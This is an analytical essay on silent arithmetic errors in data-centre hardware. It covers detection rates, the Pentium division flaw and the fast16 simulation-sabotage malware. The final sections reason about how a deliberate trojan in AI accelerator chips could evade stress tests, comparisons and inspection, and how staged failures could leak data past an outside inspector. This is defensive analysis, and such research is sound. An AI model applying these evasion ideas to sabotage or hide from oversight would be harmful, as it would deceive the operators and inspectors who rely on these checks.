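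Chip testers can make exhaustive testing practical by dividing a chip into small regions and trying every combination of inputs to each one. Mitra and colleagues consider one such method, PEPR, promising for tests in data centres, although it may need 10 to 100 times as many test patterns as usual. So far it covers only defects whose effects do not depend on earlier inputs or timing.

Only one 64-bit pattern triggers the third fault. Sharing the work among 100,000 units would cut the search from 1,750 years to about six days, but only if every unit has the fault and the testers compare the results with an independent reference. If only one unit had the fault, testing the other 99,999 could not find it. If all of them had it and the testers only compared units with each other, the results would always match.

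Known defects are far less selective than a fault limited to one 64-bit pattern. On one server that Vavelidou and colleagues tested, a vector multiplication gave wrong results about 20 billion times, with some 342,000 different inputs. Most of the faulty instructions they studied produced errors on more than a few inputs. But tests would almost certainly never have caught a fault limited to one pattern, so the lack of recorded cases is not evidence that no chip has one.

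### Error rates that differ and change

Faulty devices of the same kind can have very different error rates. At ByteDance, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in 100 million on others. The formula gives very different results across this range:

| Share of replays that go wrong | Replays for a 95% chance | Chance that a million replays find the fault |
|---|---|---|
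| All | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1% |

This spread can make a test look more thorough than it is. If half of 1,000 faulty GPUs fail once in 100 replays and the other half once in 100 million, a million replays on each GPU would find all 500 of the first kind and about five of the second. Another million would find about five more. An engineer who saw discoveries drop from about 505 to five would reasonably conclude that few faulty GPUs were left, when there were about 490. A falling rate of discoveries misled Google's engineers in the same way. Zheng and colleagues conclude that passing a stress test of fixed length is not a reliable reason to accept a GPU.

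Even on a single device, the error rate depends on the numbers it processes. Zheng and colleagues multiplied matrices on three faulty GPUs and varied the range of the input values. In 32-bit format, two of the GPUs made errors in every range, but the third made them only within certain bands of values. A test that used only values outside those bands would not find the fault, however long it ran. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound on the error rate only for the kind of inputs tested, which may differ from the inputs in real work.

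The chance of finding a rare error also depends on which test programs run and for how long. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, a longer version of the Alibaba study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured between 0.01 and several hundred errors a minute, depending on the processor and the program. At 0.01 errors a minute, a program that triggers the fault must run for five hours to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Alibaba's standard test round ran 633 programs in 10.55 hours, or one minute each. If only one of those programs triggers the fault, a round has a 1% chance of finding it. With four rounds a year, detection would take 25 years on average, but Alibaba retires its processors after about five years.

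Wang and colleagues also found processors on which every core had the same defect, but error rates differed between cores by up to several orders of magnitude, so testing one core is a poor guide to the others.

Temperature can matter more than the length of the test. By the rule of three, three clean days of testing would put an upper bound of about one error a day on the rate, but only at the temperatures tested. The Alibaba processor that failed only above 59°C passed several days of cooler tests. Where heat raises the error rate steadily, a hotter test saves time. If the rate rises tenfold for every 10°C, a test 20°C hotter needs a hundredth of the time.

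Voltage and clock speed also affect the error rate. Mitra and colleagues describe "marginal" defects, which cause errors at only some of the combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed that the manufacturer permits. Testing every combination thoroughly would take far too long in a factory.

A clean result also becomes less informative as the chip ages, because new faults can develop. Wang and colleagues report that 94% of the faults that developed after deployment at Alibaba appeared within the first three years, when the processors do most of their work. An operator therefore has to repeat the tests during those years, when a new fault can do the most harm.

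### When checks are not independent

The formula treats each check as a new chance to find the fault, but whether it is depends on the kind of error. Vavelidou and colleagues distinguish consistent errors, in which an instruction always gives the same wrong answer for the same inputs, from inconsistent ones, which also depend on the state of the chip. A tester can find a consistent error by trying enough inputs, but finding an inconsistent one also requires the right chip state, which a program can control only indirectly.

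To see how much the state matters, the team repeatedly ran a test with the same inputs on a faulty server. The first error came after anywhere from a few seconds to nearly an hour. If the inputs alone had determined the errors, it would have come at about the same time in every run, so something else was also involved. The spread doesn't show that the checks were dependent, because independent checks can produce a similar one. With an average wait of 15 minutes, for example, one run in 20 would fail within 46 seconds and one in 20 would take longer than 45 minutes.

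The places in a program where errors occurred are stronger evidence of dependence. A program usually contains the same type of instruction in many places. For most of the faulty instruction types, Vavelidou and colleagues saw errors in only a small share of those places, often under 1%. Whether an error could occur at all seems to have depended on what the chip had just done.

Suppose an instruction can fail in 1% of the places where it appears, and in those places it fails once in a million times. Its average error rate is one in 100 million, so the formula gives 300 million checks. If the tester makes all of them in one randomly chosen place, the chance of finding the fault is only 1%, because that place is probably not vulnerable, but dividing them equally among 1,000 places raises the chance to about 93%. The improvement comes entirely from testing more places, since the number of checks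 and the average error rate stay the same.

Repeating the same kind of check can miss an error every time. On one of the faulty servers, the test program stored a number and read it back three times. The first two reads were correct, probably because they used a copy in the processor's fast memory. The program then cleared that copy, which forced the processor to fetch the number from main memory, and the third read was wrong. More reads without clearing the copy would not have revealed the error.

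### Three reasons an error persists

The formula describes only one reason why an error can last, which is that it rarely occurs. An error can also occur often without anyone checking the result, or someone can notice it and blame noise or a software bug. If *c* is the share of operations that anyone checks, and *r* is the share of detected errors that engineers correctly attribute to hardware, the number of operations before a 95% chance of identifying the fault is roughly

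3 / (*p* × *c* × *r*)

If an error occurs once in a million operations, software checks every operation and engineers diagnose every error correctly, testing needs about three million operations to be likely to find it. If software checks only 1% of operations and engineers recognise only one hardware error in ten, the number rises to three billion. This calculation assumes that the three factors are independent, which they may not be. It shows why a frequent error can go undetected for as long as a rare one if checks and diagnosis miss most of its occurrences.

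Most of the documented cases have one main reason:

| Case | Why the error persisted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data pipeline | It rarely occurred, because programs seldom used the faulty instructions | An update that used them more |
| Alibaba's heat-sensitive processor | It did not occur in tests below 59°C | Tests at higher temperatures |
| Core 59 at Meta | Nothing checked the computed file sizes | Missing files |
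| 15 silent incidents at ByteDance | The training software did not check the results | Aegis, which did |
| Small errors in Adept's training run | Nobody had an identical run for comparison | Deterministic repeats |
| Rubrik's failed decryption | Stress tests did not check the instruction; engineers then blamed software | A check straight after encryption |
| Alibaba's checksum errors | The software blamed corrupted data | Weeks of debugging |
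| Loss spikes at ByteDance | Engineers first looked for software bugs | Spikes at different steps in repeated runs |
| Crashes at OpenAI | Engineers ruled out hardware because a software bug caused similar crashes | A separate analysis of each kind of crash |

Google's case is the clearest example of a rare error, but longer testing would have helped only if the tests had used the instructions that produced the error. Meta reports that core 59 computed 1.1^53 as zero every time, so a single check with that input would have found the fault.

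Checking every computation takes a lot of computing time, so some operators check a sample. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into thousands of training jobs at Google, covering 1% of their running time. Known defective accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,092 hours, close to the rate for faulty CPUs. With checks covering 1% of the time, one such accelerator would run for about 12 years on average before a check caught an error. Sampling can still find faulty chips across a large fleet because many will be caught sooner, but each one may produce many wrong results first.

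More checks do little good if people misread the alarms. One storage service at Alibaba kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksums. The data was fine, but a faulty processor was sometimes calculating the checksum incorrectly. Wang and colleagues report that it took weeks to find this out. In a second case with the same symptom, the checksum calculation was correct, but a defect in the processor's cache sometimes gave one part of the program out-of-date data. Both faults produced the same error message that a damaged disk or a software bug would have produced.

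In AI training, normal variation in the loss makes rare errors harder to detect. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Changing the network connections between GPUs also changed the loss, even without a fault, and training on 128 GPUs instead of 64 changed it by more than a faulty GPU did. An engineer who repeats a suspicious run on a smaller cluster therefore cannot tell from the loss alone whether the hardware is at fault.

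The wrong values can provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that many faulty processors kept flipping the same bits, whatever the inputs. They suggest recording which bits differ each time software detects a wrong value. Software bugs and random noise rarely produce such a pattern, so even a few matching errors could justify testing the processor.

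## Arithmetic errors shared by every machine

Operators usually find a faulty device because its results differ from those of a healthy one, as Adept and ByteDance did. An error shared by every machine produces no such difference, so evidence of it has to come from outside the machines that make it.

Two cases show where such evidence can come from. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processors divided some numbers incorrectly. In 2026 security researchers described fast16, malware from about 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations and spread to other computers on the same network. The Pentium flaw was an accidental error in the chip's design, while fast16 was deliberate but was only software.

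### A count of primes that did not match

Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* how he found the division error. He was a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, and he was counting prime numbers and summing the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. He divided the work among several computers and added a Pentium in March 1994. As a check, his program also calculated some values that other mathematicians had already published. On 13 June 1994, its count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure.

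He suspected his own program, which had about 3,000 lines. While checking it, he found a bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program into processor instructions, and for a time he thought it explained everything. He began using a corrected version on 10 September. On 4 October he noticed that the Pentium's sum of reciprocals differed from the sum on an older Intel processor, a 486, by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the difference to one pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, whose reciprocals the Pentium was getting wrong.

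His program already had a check that might have caught this. It calculated every reciprocal a second time, to many more digits, using whole-number arithmetic. But both calculations ran on the same Pentium, and the second still depended on a few floating-point operations. The second result was slightly wrong too, and the two sums differed by less than the rounding error he expected.

In mid-October Nicely ruled out the other explanations. A second Pentium, with a motherboard from a different manufacturer, made the same error, and so did a third on display in an office-supply shop. The error also appeared in spreadsheets and in another programming language, and it disappeared when he switched off the processor's floating-point unit. By 22 October, 131 days after the first symptom, he was certain the fault was in the chip.

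All three Pentiums gave the same wrong answer. Their matching results were useful evidence only because the 486 had given the right answer. Once the error was known, the match showed that the fault was in the design and not in one damaged chip.

### The missing entries in the division table

The Pentium, which Intel released in 1993, divided numbers by a faster method than the 486. The method resembles long division but works in base 4. At each step, the chip chooses one digit *q* of the quotient, subtracts *q* times the divisor *D* from the remainder *P*, and multiplies what is left by 4:

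*P*(next) = 4 × (*P* − *qD*)

The digits range from −2 to 2. Negative digits let the chip correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high, just as 3 tens minus 1 makes 29. Each digit only has to be approximately right, so the chip can look it up in a table using the first few bits of *P* and *D*. The method works as long as *P* stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times *D*.

Five of the table's 2,048 entries, near its upper edge, should have contained a 2 but contained a 0. When a division reached one of these entries, the chip subtracted nothing, which left a remainder too large for later digits to correct.

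Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed floating-point units, deduced the Pentium's division method from a list of reciprocals that it got wrong. He then predicted that the chip would make a larger error when dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. He did not own a Pentium, so he confirmed the prediction on a demonstration machine in a shop, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*. The correct answer is 1.33382045, but the Pentium returned 1.33373907.

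This division goes wrong at the ninth step. The chip has scaled the divisor to just under 1.5, and the remainder has reached about 3.9427:

| Ninth step | Correct division | Flawed Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| Digit from the table | 2 | 0 |
| Remainder after subtraction | 0.9427 | 3.9427 |
| Remainder multiplied by 4 | 3.7709 | 15.7709 |
| Value that the chip stores | 3.7709 | −0.2291 |

The last row differs because the chip can store only remainders between −8 and 8. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains that larger values wrap around, as a clock returns to 1 after 12, so 15.7709 becomes 15.7709 − 16. The remaining steps work properly but start from the wrong remainder.

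The effect is the same as subtracting 4 from the remainder before the ninth step. At that step, each unit of the remainder represents 64 in the original numbers, so the loss is 4 × 64 = 256. Dividing 256 by 3,145,727 gives 0.00008138, which is the difference between the correct quotient and the Pentium's. The relative error is about 61 parts per million, and no division on the chip is known to have a larger one.

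Intel attributed the missing entries to a script that failed to copy them into the chip's design. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, instead blames a mathematical mistake. He examined the circuit under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. All 16 are where they would be if Intel had used the wrong formula for the table's upper boundary.

The cause of the flaw affects which tests could have found it. Pratt points out that engineers who wrongly believe a division can never reach certain entries will not write tests for them. Their tests then contain the same mistake as their design. Random inputs are more likely to reach such entries because they do not depend on what the designers believed.

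### One wrong division in nine billion

Intel calculated that the flawed Pentium got about one random division in 8.77 billion wrong. The chip took about 75 minutes to do that many, so a few hours of random divisions would probably have exposed the flaw if someone had compared the answers with correct ones.

The rate is lower than one might expect from a table with five bad entries out of 2,048 because few divisions reach those entries. For a division to reach one, the scaled divisor must lie within about a thousandth below one of five values, such as 1.5 or 1.875, which is true of only about 0.5% of random divisors. The remainder must also come very close to its upper limit at some step, which rarely happens.

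Real calculations do not use random numbers. The number 2.999999, for instance, scales to just below 1.5, which is in one of the dangerous ranges. Numbers like this arise easily when a calculation that should give a whole number is very slightly off. Pratt subtracted one millionth from whole numbers below 100 and divided the results by each other. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million, so the error was over 20 million times as common as with random numbers.

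Estimates of the harm therefore depended on assumptions about users' data. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel said a user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold Pentium computers, said every 24 days. IBM also made a competing processor, and Shirriff thinks IBM's analysis used numbers chosen to trigger the error. Nicely considered Intel's estimate more realistic, though a little optimistic.

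He based this partly on the fact that none of roughly a million Pentium users had noticed the error in more than a year. But even at Intel's rate, a million users would have encountered a total of about 37 wrong divisions a year, and at IBM's rate about 15 million. Some users probably missed the wrong answers or blamed them on something else. The lack of complaints is stronger evidence that the errors did little obvious harm than that they were rare.

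### Intel's earlier discovery

Intel already knew about the flaw when Nicely contacted its support staff on 24 October. A manager told him so on 2 November. He later learned that Intel had apparently found it in May or June, while testing a similar floating-point unit for its next processor. Shirriff cites two books that credit different Intel engineers with the discovery and give slightly different dates, and he suspects that people inside the company found the flaw more than once.

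Intel considered the problem trivial and corrected it in new chips without telling its customers. Once the new chips were in use, not every Pentium had the error, and comparing an old chip with a new one could reveal it. At the software company Phar Lap, some Pentiums had the flaw in early November while others had apparently received replacement chips weeks before.

The trade paper *Electronic Engineering Times* reported the flaw on 7 November 1994, five or six months after Intel discovered it. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. In December it agreed to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

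Customers could easily confirm the flaw themselves because the same two numbers always gave the same wrong answer. Manufacturers often cannot confirm the defects in chips that Google returns to them. An error shared by every machine is hard to find by comparing machines, but once someone knows which numbers trigger it, anyone with the chip can confirm it in seconds.

A design flaw can also cause errors that vary from chip to chip. Some early 386 processors, also from Intel, multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly because the circuit's layout left too little electrical margin. The errors depended on temperature, voltage and clock speed, and some chips never made them. Intel sorted the chips and sold the bad ones for use with 16-bit software. Comparing two of these processors could have revealed the fault, even though it came from the design.

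### fast16 and the altered simulations

Software can also cause a shared error on processors that work perfectly. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of such a case, *fast16*, in April 2026. The malware, whose main files carry build dates of July and August 2005, altered certain engineering programs as Windows loaded them, so that they calculated some numbers incorrectly. The processor carried out every instruction correctly, but the malware had changed some of the instructions.

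The malware could also copy itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne notes that engineers could have exposed the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a separate system. It concludes that the attackers spread the malware so that other computers at the site would give equivalent wrong results. An engineer comparing two infected machines would have seen their results agree, as would someone comparing two flawed Pentiums.

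SentinelOne named three programs as possible targets but could not say what the altered numbers represented. In May 2026 *Fast16*, by the security company Symantec, answered much of that question and confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes, impacts and explosions. Only LS-DYNA had been on SentinelOne's list.

Symantec found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material reached extreme density. It then reduced the calculated pressure, with larger reductions at higher compression. Symantec concluded from the density at which this began that the material was uranium and that the attackers wanted to disrupt the design of a nuclear weapon. The results of a car crash simulation on the same computer would have been correct, so testing the program on an ordinary problem with a known answer would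 not have revealed the interference.

### What is known about its use and origin

The name fast16 first became public in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed the names of drivers (low-level Windows software) that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 included a note that there was nothing to see and that they should carry on.

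Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* treats the entry as a sign that someone had used the malware and that the United States or an ally had made it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) also calls the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. The entry is strong evidence that the NSA knew of fast16 and did not consider it a threat, but it does not name the country that built the malware.

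The victim's identity is also uncertain. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, believes that it was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, because of the date, the focus on uranium and the access that the attackers needed. He says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

| | Established | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Lower pressures in some LS-DYNA and AUTODYN simulations of high explosives | Delay to a nuclear weapons programme |
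| Date | Build dates in 2005 | Use from about that time |
| Use | An entry in a leaked NSA list; code for up to ten versions of the target programs | Attacks that continued for years |
| Victim | Not identified | Iran |
| Origin | Not identified | The United States, Israel or another ally |

### Twenty years without a public account

In October 2017, someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019 but could not work out what it did. According to Zero Day, he and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, eventually used AI to analyse it. When they published their findings, only one antivirus program on the site flagged the main file as malicious, and with limited confidence.

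The investigation began with a search for early malware, not with a wrong simulation. SentinelOne was looking for malware that contained the scripting language Lua, because several later espionage tools had used it. In one unremarkable file, the researchers found a path that included the name fast16, which they connected with the leaked NSA list. They discovered only afterwards that the malware changed calculations.

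SentinelOne's report came more than 20 years after the malware's build dates, but victims may have noticed something was wrong sooner. They may have found the malware and kept quiet, or seen that their results were wrong without finding out why. Symantec points out that the malware changed only certain outputs, which could have left related values inconsistent in a way an expert might recognise.

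The malware's list of program versions indicates that the attackers seem to have added code for an older version after covering a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw strange results, suspected the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then followed them. If so, the engineers noticed a symptom but blamed the wrong software. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and the attackers might instead have learned late that somebody was still using the older version.

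Albright also expects that the engineers noticed the simulated weapon failing. He told Zero Day that a reduction of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual on a graph, but that the weapon would have kept failing in the simulation. The malware could then have succeeded by leading the engineers to misunderstand these failures and change a design that already worked.

### The delays compared

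| | Pentium, Intel's discovery | Pentium, Nicely's discovery | fast16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible error | 1993, when Intel released the chip | March 1994, when he began using one | 2005, when the attackers built it |
| First known symptom | Not published | June 1994 | Unknown |
| Cause identified | May or June 1994 | October 1994 | By April 2026 |
| What exposed it | Intel's own tests | A published prime count and an older processor | Forensic analysis of an uploaded file |

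The detection delay is clearest in Nicely's case. He used a flawed chip for about three months before he saw a symptom, then spent four months diagnosing it. The delay for fast16 cannot be divided this way because nobody has published the date of the first altered simulation or of the first suspicion.

In both cases, some people knew about the error before the public did. Intel kept quiet for months, and the NSA had listed fast16 at least nine years before SentinelOne explained it. So when a shared error becomes public late, part of the delay may be due to secrecy rather than the difficulty of finding it.

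### Checks that can reveal a shared error

A second calculation is useful only if it does not depend on the part that is wrong. For the Pentium that part was the divider, and for fast16 it was the simulation program:

| Check | Flawed Pentium | fast16 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation on the same machine | Same error | Same error |
| Use another machine of the same model | Same error | Same error if it is also infected |
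| Use a different processor design | Error revealed | Same error if it runs the altered program |
| Use different software | Same error if it divides the same numbers on the chip | Error revealed, unless the malware alters that program too |
| Check whether the results are consistent with each other | Error revealed | Error possibly revealed to an expert |

Switching software might not have helped the victims of fast16 much. An engineer who doubted a result from LS-DYNA could have repeated the simulation in AUTODYN, but the malware lowered the pressures in both programs. The reductions were not always equal, so the results might have differed, but both would have supported the same wrong conclusion.

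A consistency check can expose an error without a second machine. After the Pentium flaw became public, MathWorks, which makes the mathematical software MATLAB, considered checking every division *z* = *x* / *y* by calculating

*r* = *x* − *yz*

The result should be zero, apart from rounding, but a flawed Pentium gives 256 for Coe's two numbers. The error can be detected on the flawed chip itself because the check uses multiplication and subtraction, which worked correctly. The checksum test for matrix products is similar, but it uses the same kinds of operation as the product it checks. If every multiplier on a chip made matching errors, both sides of the test could be wrong in the same way.

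MathWorks eventually chose a different solution. Its software checked the divisor before dividing and multiplied both the dividend and divisor by 15/16 if the divisor was in a range that could cause the error. This leaves the quotient unchanged but moves a divisor just below 1.5 to about 1.406, where the table is correct. This fix is possible only when engineers know exactly which numbers cause the error.

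Nicely recommends doing critical calculations twice, preferably with different processors, operating systems and application software. In the years after the Pentium affair, he encountered more than 50 other machine errors, from causes such as defective memory and disk faults. In several cases he had no reason to doubt a result until a second machine gave a different one.

Tests with stored answers, like those Meta runs on its servers, can also expose a shared error, but only if the answers came from an independent source. If engineers had computed the answers on a flawed Pentium, every other flawed Pentium would have passed the tests.

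Two different designs usually give slightly different results because of rounding, even when both work correctly, so engineers have to accept small differences. Nicely could find the Pentium's error because it was much larger than the rounding error in his high-precision calculation. In bfloat16, rounding alone can change a number by up to 0.39%, which is about 64 times the relative error in Coe's division. A shared error the size of the one in Coe's division could therefore be present in every result and still fall within the differences that engineers expect between two correct designs.

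## What accidental faults show about deliberate trojans

Nobody has published detection delays for hardware trojans in data-centre chips, so an estimate of how long one could stay hidden has to start from faults that nobody intended. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Wrong arithmetic has gone unseen in working hardware for months.
2. Standard tests miss many of the devices that produce it.
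3. Someone who designs an error can hide it at least as well as chance does.
4. A trojan in a chip's datapath could therefore stay hidden at least as long as an accidental fault.

The published record supports the claims about past faults and tests fairly well. It is harder to judge whether a designer could make a trojan as difficult to detect as these accidental faults, because the trojan must also do something useful for an attacker.

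### How long errors have gone unseen

Few cases show how long an error went unnoticed. In Rubrik's case the symptom was plain from the start, and the long search was for its cause. ByteDance found many of its faulty GPUs long after deployment but does not know when their errors began. Dixit and colleagues had identified hundreds of processors with silent errors by 2021, but they described only one in detail and did not say how long its errors went unnoticed. Meta later warned that corruption in training can be slow to show, but it also gave no dated case.

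The dates are clearer for the Pentium flaw, which a customer reported after about a million people had used the chip for more than a year. The flaw was a design error present in every chip, so the best support for the premise comes from the kind of accident most like a trojan in a chip's design. It is well documented that defects in single devices have gone unidentified for months, but only likely that they have gone unseen for that long. The longest delays may also be missing from the record, because it contains no fault that is still undetected.

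### What the test results carry over

Standard tools missed most of ByteDance's known faulty GPUs, which supports the premise that tests can miss faulty hardware. Of the eight machines that Lei and colleagues examined, one failed all five kinds of check, while two failed only one kind. An operator using any one kind of check would therefore have missed some of these machines.

These results show that a chip can pass standard tests and still compute wrongly, but the percentages cannot be used to estimate how likely a trojan is to pass. Engineers design factory tests around the ways circuits usually break, such as a point stuck at 0 or a signal that arrives late. A deliberate alteration need not resemble these faults, so a test that finds 30% of defective GPUs could find every trojan of one type and none of another.

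### Whether a designer can do as well as chance

Accidental faults often cause side effects that expose them. On one Google platform, engineers found about half of the defective machines through crashes and other suspicious events. A trojan's designer could try to avoid such side effects. Even accidental GPU faults do not always cause them. When Zheng and colleagues applied Hardware Sentinel, Meta's crash-based detection method, to GPUs they knew were faulty, it detected only 17.5% of them.

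A trojan could also be designed to cause an error on only a single 64-bit pattern. It would then be far more selective than the known defects, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. Errors on ByteDance's GPUs typically became more frequent with age, but a trojan's errors need not, so engineers would get no better chance of catching them later.

The way engineers diagnose errors can also help hide an alteration, depending on how many chips have it. If only one chip does and engineers blame software, the chip stays in service. If they blame ageing, they are wrong about the cause but still remove the chip, which ends the attack. An alteration in every chip would be harder to identify. Google's engineers suspected hardware because the errors came from the same few machines, and OpenAI's ruled out hardware because crashes came from several regions. By the same reasoning, an error on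 every machine would look like a software bug, and replacing a chip would not remove it.

Accidental faults also have advantages over deliberate trojans in evading tests. At Alibaba's rate of 361 faulty processors per million, a large operator sees hundreds of different defects, and the ones that evade tests longest are the extreme cases among them. A trojan's designer has far fewer attempts and has to match those extreme cases, not the typical defect.

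Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that nobody can patch or remove a silicon trojan after fabrication. The attacker cannot update it either, while operators keep changing their checks. Meta, for example, can run a new test across its fleet within a couple of weeks. A chip designed to pass one year's tests may have to operate for several more years under checks its designer never saw.

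### Authors who compare the two

Papers from data-centre operators rarely discuss tampering. Zheng and colleagues list environmental effects, hardware bugs and degradation as the typical causes of silent data corruption. If every copy of a training job contained the same wrong result, they would fall back on testing the suspect machines against machines known to be good and with the vendor's diagnostics. That is reasonable for independent defects, but if the design itself were altered, the "good" machines would have the same error and the diagnostics might not test for it.

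*HAMLOCK* (2025), a study of trojans in accelerators for small devices, argues that a failure caused by a trojan would be nearly impossible to trace because it would look like a random hardware glitch. ByteDance's experience weakens this claim, since its engineers have traced dozens of apparently random glitches to individual GPUs and could take those GPUs out of service without knowing the cause. Looking like a glitch may hide the attacker's intention for much longer than it keeps the altered chip in service.

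Two papers from 2015 treat accidental faults and deliberate trojans as overlapping categories. *TPAD*, which proposes a way to prevent and detect trojans, counts deliberate changes to a circuit's timing or rate of ageing as trojans. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* distinguishes functional trojans, which add or remove components, from parametric ones, which make a chip less reliable. A parametric trojan causes errors or failures when the affected part is under heavy load. Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in accelerators with accidental faults, which made fewer errors when less busy.

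The record of accidental faults applies almost directly to a parametric trojan, because the trojan is a real defect in the chip and the same tests should find it about as often. But the attacker then has almost no control over the result. In the fine-tuning tests, only one of the 15 faulty machines at Amazon clearly ruined any models.

Weakening many chips would also raise the number of faulty ones, and an operator could notice that. In a delivery of 10,000 chips with the usual rate of one in 1,000, about ten should be faulty. The operator would easily notice 100 more, but five more would bring the total to only about 15, and chance alone produces 15 or more in about 8% of such deliveries. Normal variation between designs would make a small increase even harder to detect, since Google's rates varied almost sixfold across its platforms.

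*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to visible failures in a data centre whose owner may be hiding something from an outside inspector. At one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 a day, and the owner could stage some of them to send information out. The paper estimates that staged failures could leak about 1,000 bits a day at normal failure rates. It suggests screening for suspicious rates, which would limit the leak but not prevent it. Silent errors are harder to screen because nobody has a complete count of them.

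### Staying hidden and having an effect

Most accidental errors did little measurable harm, which may be why so many went unnoticed. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs changed values by less than 0.001, and Zheng and colleagues expect later calculations to absorb such errors.

Most faults can therefore go undetected even when engineers catch most of the damaging ones. For example, if 100 of 1,000 faults do serious damage, and engineers notice 90 of those and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, then 82% of all faults go unnoticed but only 10% of the damaging ones do. An attacker who relied on the 82% figure would badly overestimate the chance that a damaging trojan would go unnoticed.

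This objection is strongest against a trojan meant to make models generally worse, because engineers measure general damage, and weaker against one with a narrow effect. fast16, for example, left ordinary simulations correct and changed only those of interest to the attackers. The experiments on faulty hardware do not test whether wrong arithmetic could change a trained model in a chosen way while leaving everything else intact. Accidental errors changed test answers, but in no particular direction.

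A trojan's effect would also depend on decisions that its designer does not make. Amazon's faulty machines did more harm when training was less stable, and developers choose the settings that determine stability, often years after the chip was designed. An error tuned to change one training run slightly might do nothing in another and ruin a third.

Having an effect also exposes a trojan to checks on real work. It can be inactive during tests, but it has to produce wrong results in use. Suppose the attack needs *k* wrong results, and a check that would recognise them covers a randomly chosen share *c* of operations. The chance of catching at least one is

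1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

With a 1% share, an attack that needs one wrong result has a 1% chance of being caught. One that needs 100 has a 63% chance, and one that needs 300 has a 95% chance. Unlike in stress tests, the operator does not have to guess which inputs matter, because the real workload supplies them. The method is weak against attacks that need very few errors. In the simulations, single errors seldom had any lasting effect on training, but an error in one encryption or one safety-critical calculation could matter a great deal.

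### When the same inputs always give the same error

Accidental faults are usually irregular. Lei and colleagues found that during training, the time between repeats of an error on a given GPU ranged from seconds to days. Waiting for the error to return makes diagnosis slow.

A trojan that always responds to the same inputs would save engineers this wait. Once they had the right step and a healthy chip for comparison, a single replay would reveal the error, and they could repeat it at will. They could also show it to the manufacturer, which often cannot reproduce an accidental fault.

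The same regularity would hide the error from a replay on the altered chip itself, including the recomputation checks in Aegis and the repeated instructions in ITHICA. Their record against irregular faults is therefore a poor guide to how well they would detect a consistent trojan. If the error depended on something other than the replayed inputs, as many accidental errors do, a second run on the same chip might expose it, but engineers would again have trouble reproducing it.

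### One altered chip or all of them

If every chip of a design has the same alteration, comparing the chips with each other won't reveal it. But anyone who has one can look for the error and confirm it, as happened with the Pentium. For a widely sold AI chip, that includes customers, competitors and security researchers.

Altering only some chips reduces that risk and makes physical inspection less effective. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a factory that puts a trojan into a small fraction of the chips in a batch. Detailed inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and may miss the altered ones. If five chips in a batch of 100 contain the trojan, destroying three at random gives a 14% chance of finding one. The buyer would have to destroy 45 for a 95% chance.

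A buyer who only inspects samples can miss a trojan placed in some chips but not others, though comparing results from altered and unaltered chips can expose it. An operator who only compares identical machines can miss a trojan they all share, which inspecting a sample might reveal.

### Which checks should find a rare deliberate error

The table separates operators' and researchers' measurements of accidental or injected faults from inferences about a rare, deliberate error. The last two columns assume that this error always gives the same wrong result for the same inputs.

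| Check | Accidental or injected faults (measured) | Rare error in one chip (reasoned) | Rare error in all chips (reasoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | 20–37.5% of known faulty GPUs (Zheng and colleagues); 2 of 8 faulty machines (Lei and colleagues) | Unlikely | Unlikely; impossible if the stored answers contain the same error |
| Replay on the same device | Comparison with recomputed results found 12 of Aegis's 18 incidents | No | No |
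| Comparison of identical devices | All known faulty GPUs; 91% of injected errors | Yes, if the compared work triggers it | No |
| Checksum tests | Often detected errors on 1 of Amazon's 15 faulty machines, and few or none on the others; 76% of injected exponent flips with a better limit | Yes, if the error exceeds the rounding limit and the test covers that product | Same as for one chip, unless the errors on both sides cancel |
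| Another vendor's chip, or software | No measured rate; individual successes with the Pentium and at Rubrik | Yes, if the compared work triggers it and the error exceeds normal rounding differences | Same as for one chip, unless the reference contains the same error |
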